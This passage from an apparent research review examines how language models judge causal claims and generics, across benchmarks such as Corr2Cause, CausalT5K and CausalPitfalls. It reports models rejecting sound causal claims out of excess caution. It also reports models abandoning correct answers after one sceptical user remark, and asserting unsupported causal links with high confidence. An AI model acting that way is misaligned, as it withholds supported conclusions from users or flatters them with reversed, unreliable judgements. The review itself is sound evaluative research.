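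The models differed more in how sure they were. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one label and about 1.39 when it spreads the probability evenly over four. The Pythia and GPT-J models scored between 1.32 and 1.35, so they were close to guessing and gave the four labels nearly equal probability. Qwen scored 0.29. It usually gave its chosen label a probability above 95%, but it was wrong two times in three.

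Whether a sentence had appeared in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. For models trained on the Pile, accuracy on older and newer sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. In a second test, these models chose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, and they picked the original 24.8% of the time, which is about chance. This is some evidence that models don't sort sentences by recalling them, although models rarely memorise a sentence that appears only once in their training data.

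Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causation, which seems too strong. Small models of that generation often fail at multiple-choice questions of any kind, and a model that can't follow the instructions will guess even if it represents causation. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned causal patterns without being able to apply them in the test.

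Specialised classifiers again did better in a test from May 2026. For *PubMedCausal*, Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 short passages from PubMed abstracts and asked models to find the 13% that contained a causal claim. PubMedBERT, a biomedical model similar to BioBERT, was trained on half the passages and got an F1 of 0.74 for the causal class on the other half. The best general model working from a prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B, got 0.41. It found 64% of the causal passages, but 70% of the passages it labelled causal were not causal according to the annotators. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also leaned towards the label "causal", while Falcon-40B leaned away from it.

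Llama 3.3 and the other general models in this test are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. What counts as causal is also less clear than the scores suggest. Before discussing their disagreements, PubMedCausal's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.48 on whether a passage was causal at all.

### Sorting without judging the evidence

A classifier that does well may be relying mostly on cue words. PubMedBERT found 84% of the passages in which an explicit marker such as "cause" signalled a causal relation, but only 50% of those in which readers had to infer every causal relation from the context. The word-counting program's 77% accuracy also suggests this. Cue words are legitimate evidence of what a sentence states, but they help little with a causal claim that has no marker.

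Even perfect sorting would not show whether a claim is justified, since "nutrition education improved children's diets" is classed as direct causal whether it follows a randomized trial or a survey. Wang and Yu ran their classifier on the abstracts of 81,132 observational studies and found a causal claim in 31% of the conclusions, but they acknowledge that they did not assess the strength of each study's evidence. Some of those claims may be justified, since careful methods can sometimes support a causal conclusion without a trial.

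Their results also show that the wording models learn to copy varies with both the study design and the authors. Causal language was less common in cross-sectional studies, which measure people at a single point in time, than in follow-up studies, as the strength of the designs would suggest. But it was also more common among smaller teams and less experienced authors, and among authors in Italy and Germany than among those in the United States, after adjustment for topic, journal and study design.

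### Comparing a claim with its source

Exaggeration detection compares the strength of a claim in two texts. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, assembled 663 pairs, each with the main conclusion of a paper's abstract and the matching sentence from its press release. Experts had already rated the strength of each claim, on a scale that amounts to 0 for a statement that there is no relationship, 1 for a correlation, 2 for a conditional causal claim and 3 for a direct one. A press release counts as exaggerating if its claim is rated higher than the abstract's. By this measure, 144 press releases exaggerated the finding, 113 downplayed it and 406 matched it.

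The best system labelled the two sentences separately and then compared the labels, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.61. Systems trained mainly to judge the pair directly reached 0.47 at most, though they had far fewer labelled examples. The hardest pairs combined a direct causal claim with a conditional one, partly because a single labelling mistake can hide the difference between them. Suppose an abstract says that a diet "is associated with" less heart disease (1) and the press release says that it "prevents" heart disease (3). A classifier that mistakes the second claim for a conditional one (2) still correctly reports an exaggeration. If the abstract says "may prevent" (2), the same mistake makes the two sentences look equally strong.

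The abstract is the standard here, so a press release that repeats an overstated abstract counts as accurate. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each claim with the evidence in the body of its own paper. The researchers took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models picked out the supporting passages, tables and figures, then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored it once from the paper alone and again with each peer review, and the researchers averaged the scores for test claims. As a check, two researchers with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims. Agreement between people and models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance.

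James and colleagues then tested how well a single model could reproduce the averaged scores. They used a concordance measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement and falls if a model's scores are consistently too high or too low. Without extra training, the best models reached 0.49. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.32 to 0.58 when it could also see the figures. The target scores came from a panel of language models, so these numbers mainly measure agreement with that panel. Only the small human check compares scores directly with expert judgement.

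In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence from one paper fixed and rewrote a claim about how its model's internal representations move during training. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several influences scored 0.1. This ranking is sensible, but a model could produce it by scoring "prove" high and "suggest" low without checking the evidence. A more informative experiment would keep "We formally prove" and add a valid proof to the evidence. The score should then drop sharply if the model is comparing the claim with its support, but stay high if it is reacting to the verb.

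## Judging whether the evidence supports a causal claim

A model judging whether the evidence supports a causal claim can make two opposite errors. It can assert causation without enough evidence, for example by concluding from the coffee survey that coffee causes cancer. It can also withhold a causal claim that the evidence supports, for example by objecting that correlation is not causation when the source is a sound randomized trial.

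Overall accuracy does not distinguish accepting unsupported claims from rejecting supported ones. On a test with 50 supported claims and 50 unsupported ones, a model that accepts everything scores 50%, and so does a model that rejects everything. An evaluation can separate the two errors by reporting both the share of supported claims that the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Better judgement can raise both shares, while extra caution tends to raise the second and lower the first.

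### Deducing causes from correlations

A tester can keep a model from relying on remembered facts by naming the variables with letters instead of words such as "fever" and "coffee". Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in Corr2Cause, the test in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Their program generated the possible causal graphs with two to six variables, computed which correlations each graph implies, and grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations. Each test item gives the correlations for one group and a causal hypothesis, which is valid only if it is true in every graph in the group.

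Take a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C? The test rules out hidden variables, so one link must join A and C and another must join B and C. A and B have no direct link, because it would make them correlate. Each of the two links can point either way, which gives four possible graphs:

| Graph | A and B overall | A and B once C is known | Does A directly cause C? |
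|---|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | Correlated | Independent | Yes |
| B → C → A | Correlated | Independent | No |
| A ← C → B | Correlated | Independent | No |
| A → C ← B | Independent | Correlated | Yes |

Only the last graph makes A and B independent overall, so the hypothesis is valid. If the item had instead said that A and B are independent once C is known, the first three graphs would all fit. A causes C in only one of them, so the hypothesis would be invalid. A might still cause C, but the correlations don't show whether it does, so the right response is to withhold the claim.

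About 15% of the hypotheses in the test set were valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would have been right 85% of the time. GPT-4 was right 65% of the time. It rejected more than half of the valid hypotheses, and about four in five of those it accepted were invalid. LLaMA 7B accepted nearly every hypothesis, and the smallest GPT-3 model accepted none. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.29 and the best of the 17 models reached 0.33, compared with 0.20 for random guessing.

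Models fine-tuned on more than 200,000 items apparently learned much more about the items' phrasing than about the rules behind them. The best one, a version of RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.95. Its score fell to 0.55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning, and to 0.68 when they kept the wording but renamed the variables A, B and C as Z, Y and X. LLaMA 2 7B's score fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 in both tests.

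These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The puzzles also assume there are no hidden variables, which researchers running a real survey would have to argue for.

*CLadder*, another 2023 test with Zhijing Jin as first author, gives the model a causal graph and asks for a calculation. The coffee population would make a suitable item, with its percentages supplied and smoking named as the confounder. Some items contradict common sense so that reciting memorized facts doesn't help. In *CausalT5K*, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) count about 10,000 CLadder questions across the three levels of Pearl's ladder, and object that such tests measure symbolic manipulation, while real cases are ambiguous. Because CLadder supplies the causal graph, the model also doesn't have to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support a causal claim.

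### Sound designs and traps

Geng and colleagues built their own benchmark of 5,147 short cases from ten fields, including medicine, law and sport. Students wrote the first cases, language models produced variations on them, and the students checked the results.

In about 700 cases, the question is whether a claim is justified. Some describe one of eight sound designs, such as a randomized trial, a lottery, or a comparison of people just above and just below a cut-off. In one case, a server failure cuts off a public defender's office from its digital files for two weeks, and plea bargains fall by 15% compared with a matching district that kept its files. The reference answer is that the claim "access to the files increases plea bargaining" is justified, because the failure had nothing to do with the lawyers or the defendants. But the fall could be within the normal variation from one fortnight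 to the next, so rejecting the claim isn't obviously a mistake.

Other cases contain one of ten traps. One is survivorship bias, as when an owner launches 20 funds, still markets only one, and advertises that fund's ten years of beating the market. Another is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is the cause.

About 3,200 more cases test what Geng and colleagues call a "wise refusal", in which the model has to name the flaw, ask for the missing fact that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the claim. One case describes an online forum where many people say that a carnivore diet cured their autoimmune problems. The model should point out that people who felt worse probably left, ask what happened to everyone who started the diet, and decline to conclude that it works. The instructions to the students rule out "more research is needed" as too vague. They recommend questions such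 as whether patients' exercise habits began before or after the diagnosis, where the two possible answers lead to opposite conclusions.

Every one of these cases is labelled "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would get them all right. The cases therefore cannot be used to test whether a model rejects causal claims that the evidence supports. In one case, a college awards scholarships by lottery and the winners enrol full-time more often. The case is labelled "no", although its accompanying explanation is correct that a true lottery supports the causal claim.

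The remaining 1,200 or so cases concern counterfactuals, such as whether Portland would have won six basketball championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan. The reference answer in this example is that nobody can tell.

The published results come from smaller pilot sets. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from 100 cases that ask whether a claim is justified, and the last two from 304 diagnosis cases in which a user challenged the model's first answer:

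| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Correct before challenge | Correct after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 97% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 62% | 87% |

Before any challenge, almost all the errors on the first set were failures to accept sound claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for none of the traps but rejected two in five sound claims. Chang had noticed that this model tends to list missing causal conditions, which may explain some of these rejections. The sample is small, though, and some of the rejected claims may have been as debatable as the one about the server failure.

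In the counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 wrongly treated a settled question as undetermined in 15% of its answers and invented a causal mechanism in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 3.5 made these errors in 8% and 34% of its answers, respectively.

### Giving up a correct judgement

The pilot challenged each model's answer with a remark such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink". The remark adds no evidence, but it implies the other answer when a question has only two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 75% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, so it mostly changed its answer whether or not it had been right. GPT-3.5 also corrected all its mistakes but abandoned only 21% of its correct answers, so its accuracy rose. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13% of its correct answers and corrected 65% of its wrong ones. If most correct answers in the pilot were refusals, as they are in the full benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went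 from refusing too readily to making unwarranted causal claims after one sceptical remark.

Geng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more likely to give in. Five models are hardly enough to establish this, and the results for two of them are evidence against it. GPT-5.2 was the newest and gave in least, while Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, gave in as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

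In a second pilot with 1,000 cases, models recognised between 77% and 91% of the traps but corrected their final answer in only about half of those cases. (The paper defines one column of its results as the uncorrected share but uses it in calculations as the corrected share. The figures lie between 48% and 55%, so "about half" holds either way.) A model can therefore write that two groups differ in age and income and still conclude that the treatment worked, so noticing the flaw doesn't help a reader who sees only the conclusion.

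### Working from raw data

The stories in CausalT5K point to the flaw fairly openly. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models the data and let them find the problem. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 15 challenges, each with five simulated datasets of more than 500 records and five versions of a question. One challenge is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within each subgroup. An invented example with 200 patients shows how this happens:

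| | Took the drug | Recovered | No drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Old | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Total | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall, but less often within each age group. Young patients recover more easily, and they were also more likely to take the drug. If age is the only confounder, the drug does harm.

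The easiest version of the question names the confounder and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. Later versions contain fewer hints, and the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of ten models, earned 61% of the available points on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. When it wrote code to analyse the data before answering, it earned 57% and 33%. Code helped mainly when the model had few hints. Across all questions, o4-mini averaged 41% without code and 43% with it.

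These percentages measure how well the models' answers met a rubric, not how often the models made false causal claims. GPT-4o graded the answers, giving points for steps such as identifying the confounder and comparing subgroups. A model could lose points for drawing the wrong conclusion or for giving a vague but harmless answer. The grading seems reasonable, since GPT-4o's scores on 150 answers differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

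Two case studies by Du and colleagues show unwarranted claims more directly. In the first, models received data on a drink and people's health, with the drink named either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful even when the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so it was right only half the time. In the second, the researchers asked whether real data on Dutch research grants showed bias in favour of men. All the models they tested attributed the differences in success rates to either gender or Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis supports neither explanation, because the differences within disciplines are small enough to be due to chance.

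Leban and Sun tested six newer AI agents in *CausalDS* (July 2026), according to the AI Accelerator Institute. The agents used code to analyse invented datasets and were supposed to abstain when the data could not justify a confident answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a score of 0.278 (lower is better) and a pass rate of 82.4%. GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate but came fifth with 0.561. Gemma 4 26B submitted a valid answer to every task but came last. The AI Accelerator Institute suspects that it answered when it should have abstained, though poor calculations could also explain its rank. The overall score combines abstention with skills such as coding and estimating uncertainty, so it doesn't separate unwarranted answers from other failures.

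### Seeing links that are not there

Psychologists have long studied unwarranted causal claims in people with the contingency judgement task. Participants see a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered, and then rate how well the medicine works. The relevant quantity is the difference between two recovery rates. If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients do too, the difference is

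P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which this difference was zero. Each listed 20 to 100 patients. The models had to reply with a single number from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), and the correct answer was 0.

GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76 and never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41 and answered 0 in 4.6% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33 and answered 0 in 20.5%. Carro and colleagues say this supports the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding causation.

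The experiment doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. The correct answer lay at the end of the scale, so any error counted as a causal illusion, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. Small samples also leave some doubt. With 50 patients in each group and a recovery rate of 40% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible. Some scenarios used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, where prior knowledge is a good reason to expect a benefit whatever the records show. But prior knowledge can't explain the whole result, because ratings were slightly higher for invented and unnamed treatments. A rating of 76 is also far too high for a medicine with no visible benefit.

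None of the scenarios contained a link, so the experiment measures only whether models claim one that the evidence doesn't support. A model that always answered 0 would have scored perfectly without reading the records. The models were also instructed to give only a number, so they could not compare the recovery rates in writing.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In the first, participants read about two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds was the same. The second task repeated this with good and bad news about two companies. In the third, participants rated how likely it was that two events were connected,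 from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one example, the participant's boss and a coworker suddenly exchange many emails, and the next day the boss refuses the participant a promotion at a meeting.

| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

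The first two tasks are weaker evidence of an illusion than they seem. Suppose a participant starts by treating every possible share of good deeds in each community as equally likely. After reading the statements, the participant's best estimate of that share is (18 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 68% for the larger community and (9 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 67% for the smaller. The larger community is then a slightly better choice, and a participant who has to choose might pick it every time.

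Mai and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version in which the smaller group had the better record, though only by two or three percentage points. In seven of eight combinations of model and task, the models still chose the larger group significantly more often. When both groups were the same size, the models usually chose the one with the better record. They can therefore use proportions, but the number of good deeds often outweighs a small difference in proportion.

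The third task is closer to a causal judgement. A flurry of emails is a reasonable ground for some suspicion, so no rating is objectively correct, and comparing the models' ratings with people's is more informative than measuring their distance from 4. Mai and colleagues also varied the evidence. GPT-5.2 gave average ratings of 2.55 when the order of events argued against a connection, 6.24 for the original ambiguous story, and 6.98 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision. The other three models tested this way put the versions in the same order. GPT-5.2 evidently distinguishes strong evidence from weak, but it rates an ambiguous story almost as highly as a documented one.

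Asking the models to think step by step reduced the average rating, though it remained 11% above the human one. Mai and colleagues also tried a more specific reminder to consider other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty. They tested it on three small open models:

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.94 | 4.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.12 | 3.80 |
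| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 4.14 | 3.44 |

The reminder clearly reduces unwarranted assertions on the ambiguous stories. It is less clear whether it improves judgement, because the researchers did not test it on the version in which records prove the coworker's influence. If ratings fell just as much there, the reminder would only have replaced unwarranted assertions with unwarranted doubt.

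### Direct and indirect causes

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) took six published causal graphs on subjects such as COVID-19, liver disease and river ecology. For every ordered pair of variables in each graph, they asked 12 open-weight models whether the first directly causes the second. An indirect cause acts through another variable, as when exposure to a virus leads to a positive test through infection.

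The models called 40% of the indirect links direct. They also answered "yes" for 36% of pairs in which B directly causes A, and for 28% of the remaining pairs, in which A has no influence on B. When they mistook an indirect link for a direct one and stated their confidence, that confidence was at least 80% in about four out of five cases.

Some of these mistakes are more serious than others. Wrongly adding "directly" to the true claim "Exposure causes a positive test" only misstates the mechanism. A reversed link, or one between variables with no causal path from the first to the second, is an unwarranted causal claim. The latter group was by far the largest, so it produced almost nine in ten of the false "yes" answers despite having the lowest error rate.

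Whether a link is direct also depends on which variables a graph includes. Infection causes fever directly in a graph that leaves out prostaglandin E2 and indirectly in one that includes it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their reference graphs reflect such choices and that some of the supposed errors may be defensible.

The models missed many real links as well. The largest graph has 186 variables and describes a system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. On this graph, the models found a little under half of the direct links, and only about 2% of the links they asserted were in the graph. Larger models did better on some of the smaller graphs but no better on this one.

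The balance between the two errors could depend heavily on the question format. In a follow-up on four of the graphs, Llama 3.3 70B found only 8% of the direct links when it answered "yes" or "no" about each direction separately, but 80% when it had to choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". Of the links it asserted, 16% were correct with the first format and 15% with the second.

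## Telling definitions and conventions from findings

Causal claims often contain a verb such as "reduces", which helps a model recognise them, but definitions rarely have such a marker. "Ants are insects", "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios" all pair a plural noun with a property, but different things make them true. An animal that was not an insect would not count as an ant, so the first sentence is close to a definition. The second describes what tigers are like as a kind. The third is true only because most cars happen to have a radio.

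All three are generics, general sentences with no "all", "most" or "some". They make a good test because a model cannot tell them apart by grammar. Counting cases isn't enough either, because whether people accept a generic doesn't depend only on how many cases fit it. People accept "lions have manes" but not "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true of few mosquitoes, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians.

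### Belonging to a kind and being common in it

*Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2006) reports six experiments on how people connect a kind of thing with its properties. People see a principled connection between being a dog and having four legs, meaning that they think dogs have four legs because they are dogs. They see only a statistical connection between being a dog and being brown. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, 2021) gives the example of a watch, which tells the time because it is a watch. A watch may also be made of steel or be lying on the nightstand. A generic statement about watches can mention that they are made of steel, but not that they are lying on the nightstand.

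Psychologists can test for a principled connection by asking people for explanations. "It has four legs because it is a dog" sounds natural, while "it is brown because it is a dog" sounds odd. They can also ask what ought to be true. A dog with three legs lacks something it should have, but nothing is wrong with a white dog. Four-year-olds draw the distinction about as clearly as adults do.

A principled connection differs from a definition. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, and people had to look at dogs to learn how many legs they have, so "dogs have four legs" is an empirical claim, though a different sort from "dogs are brown". Prasada and Dillingham (2009), in *Representation of Principled Connections*, accordingly separate principled connections from logical, statistical and causal ones. Only sentences like "ants are insects" come close to definitions, and Quine would have doubted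 even those. A model that passes a test on generics has shown that it can separate what belongs to a kind from what is common in it, but it might still mistake "dogs have four legs" for a definition.

### Recovering the distinction from text

Because the grammar of a generic doesn't show which kind of connection it expresses, some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn the distinction by association alone. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested this claim on language models in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*. The newest model they tested is GPT-4, because they published the paper at a conference in 2024, before posting it in July 2026.

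They first collected ratings from 84 people on 208 generics. Participants rated how true each sentence was, from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), both in its plain form and with a "because" clause in front. The clause barely affects a principled property but sharply lowers the rating of a statistical one:

| Sentence | Plain form | With "because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
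| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Participants also estimated each property's prevalence, meaning how likely a member of the kind is to have it. Principled properties are more common on average, so a model could separate them from statistical properties fairly well using prevalence alone. Hu and colleagues therefore controlled for prevalence with regression, which in effect compares principled and statistical properties that are equally common. People's "because" ratings still separated the two groups almost as well as they did without this control.

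The researchers measured how similarly six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, internally represented pairs such as "airplanes" and "have wings". Principled properties scored higher than statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared once prevalence was held constant. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the "because" sentences, as people had done, and the researchers averaged 15 ratings of each sentence. With prevalence held constant, the difference between the two groups of properties was barely significant for GPT-3.5 (t = 2.05, p = 0.04) but clear for GPT-4 (t = 5.18).

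Hu and colleagues conclude that a model can in principle learn the distinction from language alone. GPT-4's result supports this, although its developers also trained it to answer questions, with help from people who knew the distinction. The result is weaker evidence that size made the difference, since the small models were not given the "because" question and it is not obvious how a similarity score between "airplanes" and "have wings" could express the distinction. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4 may have learned "sophisticated causal models" of things and their properties. This goes beyond the data, because a model can learn that wings belong to airplanes as a kind without learning what wings do.

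### Ducks that lay eggs and cars that have radios

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of question to all twelve of their models. These ranged from small open models to two reasoning models released in 2026. The questions used 84 generics that psychologists had sorted into seven types of twelve. Three types express principled connections: near-definitions ("ants are insects"), properties of most members ("tigers are striped") and properties of a minority ("ducks lay eggs"). The other four include merely common properties ("cars have radios"), striking properties ("mosquitoes carry malaria") and false generalisations ("rooms are round").

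Each model rated how characteristic the property was of the kind, from −3 to +3. Every model gave the three principled types a higher average than the other four, but most principled properties are also common, so the comparison between ducks and cars is more informative. Only female ducks lay eggs, and people judge the properties in the duck-egg group to be slightly less common than those in the car-radio group (69% against 74% on average). A model that relied on prevalence would rate the car-radio group higher.

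| Model | Principled types minus the rest | "Ducks lay eggs" type minus "cars have radios" type, prevalence held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.97 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 4.20 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.94 | 2.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.41 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.76 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.94 | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 1.24 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.44 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.45 | 0.24 (not significant) |
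| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.02 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.03 | −1.12 (not significant) |

Seven of the twelve models pass. Size explains little, since three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters pass and Llama 3.1 70B has the worst score. The two newest models have the largest gaps, which may mean that later training helps, but two models are too few to establish that. The test has only twelve sentences of each type, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the distinction.

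The models had help, because the question included an explanation that a kind is disposed to have its characteristic properties, while other properties are merely common among its members. A pass therefore means that a model can apply the distinction once it has been explained. We can see whether models use the distinction unprompted by looking at which generics they accept when asked only how acceptable a sentence is.

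For people, *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint* had proposed a statistical rule. It uses prevalence, P, on a scale from 0 to 100, and cue validity, C, which is how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to +3. For generics that describe a property, predicted acceptability on a scale from −3 to +3 is

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC.

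For a rare property (P = 10) that is also a poor clue to the kind (C = 0), the formula gives −1.4, a rejection. If the property is a good clue (C = 2), the formula gives +0.7, a mild acceptance, which is roughly what happens with mosquitoes and malaria. But the formula fails for "Canadians are right-handed". With P = 90 and the lowest possible cue validity (C = −3), it predicts a mild acceptance of about +1, whereas people reject the sentence.

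Most of the larger models reject it too, and nearly all twelve rate right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians. Almost every model rates a sentence as more acceptable when the property is more characteristic, even after accounting for P and C. This is better evidence than the direct ratings, because the acceptability question doesn't mention the distinction.

These results do not show that the models have a separate concept of what belongs to a kind. Psychologists disagree about whether people need one. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* describes theories on which no simple formula captures when people accept a generic. *Generics and Alternatives* replies that the failure of one rule, "accept it if most members have the property", does not rule out every statistical account, and it proposes one that combines probabilities with assumptions about causes. If that approach is right,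 a model could pass these tests by using richer statistics than prevalence.

Most models' acceptability ratings were influenced most by whether they rated the sentence as factually accurate. For sentences about people, the accuracy rating did not depend only on how common the trait is. The models agreed that most engineers are male, yet rated "engineers are male" as inaccurate and as claiming too much. They may have interpreted the sentence as a claim about what engineers are like as a kind, which would be false. But developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, so a model could reject the sentence for that reason without distinguishing this claim from one about most engineers.

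Abassy and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states of the six smallest models. In each model, they found a direction associated with higher ratings of characteristicness when other factors were held constant. Pushing the hidden state along that direction while the model judged a generic raised the sentence's acceptability rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points per unit of push. A random direction moved the rating by about 0.1 at most. Giving uncharacteristic items the positions of characteristic ones, and vice versa, had an effect of 0 to 0.4 points, while the corresponding swap for factual accuracy moved ratings by up to 1.8 points. These models evidently have some internal information about characteristicness that can change their judgements, but its effect is modest for changes of realistic size.

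### Reading "birds fly" as "all birds fly"

When the small models rejected a generic, the reason they gave was often that it implied "all". If "birds fly" means that all birds fly, it is false because penguins don't. The same misreading can also lead a model to infer too much from a generic it accepts.

We can reasonably infer that Tweety flies from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", but we have to withdraw the conclusion if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Logicians call such an inference defeasible. A deductive inference, such as from "all squares have four sides" to "this square has four sides", allows no exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics such as "birds fly". On the 15 uncontroversial patterns, two of the best models, Claude 3 Opus and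 GPT-4, answered 96.5% and 93.5% of the questions correctly, while several weaker models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also varied the question to see whether models treat a generic as a universal claim. For the simplest pattern, with the premise that Chuck is a cat, the averages over all 28 models were as follows:

| Other premise | Question | Correct answer | Answered correctly |
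|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute | Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 81% |
| Cats are cute | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25% |
| All cats are cute | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 75% |

The models could answer only "yes" or "no". On average, they answered that the conclusion followed deductively about 75% of the time, whether or not the premise included "all". A habit of saying "yes" can't fully explain this, because when a further premise stated that the expected conclusion was false in this case, the models correctly declined to draw it 87% of the time.

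One more charitable explanation is that a model might take the technical phrase "deductively follow" to mean little more than "follow". People make a similar mistake, and many accept "all ducks lay eggs" after accepting "ducks lay eggs". Another is that the average over 28 models includes many weak ones. The result is still a poor sign for definitional claims in particular, because a definition supports a deduction, unlike a generic statement about what is usual.

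Among models that scored above 75% when they answered immediately, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points when they reasoned step by step first, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read through three models' mistakes and found opposite errors about what type of claim a generic is. Some answers treated the generic as a universal claim and took a single exception to refute it. Others treated it as a statistical claim and rejected it because the property might not be common enough.

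### Disagreements about words

Two speakers can agree on every observation and still disagree about a framework-dependent claim because they use a word differently. Two nurses, for example, might agree that a patient's temperature is 37.8 °C but disagree about whether that is a fever. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic disagreement because it is about how to use a word, not about the facts. A disagreement about whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable is usually metalinguistic, while one about whether a tomato is healthier than an apple is factual.

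A model that doesn't notice when a disagreement is about the meaning of a term will present a choice of words as a correction of fact. Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, looked for such disagreements in ordinary fact-checking. They drew 250 entries from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. For each entry, nine models from 2024 read a matching Wikipedia abstract, explained their reasoning and judged whether the entry was true. GPT-4o then read the reasoning behind each "false" verdict and decided whether the disagreement with Wikidata was about the meaning of a term.

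One entry was "chocolate, made from material, sugar". Claude 3 Haiku labelled it false. Its explanation was that chocolate comes from roasted and ground cacao seeds and that makers add sugar to produce sweet chocolate, so sugar is not a primary ingredient. This doesn't contradict what Wikidata's editors believe about the recipe. The entry is true of sweet chocolate if "made from" covers every ingredient, but false if it covers only the main one. Haiku used the narrower meaning and presented its verdict as fact. It did not mention that the answer depends on the meaning of "made from", although its reasoning contained everything needed to show this.

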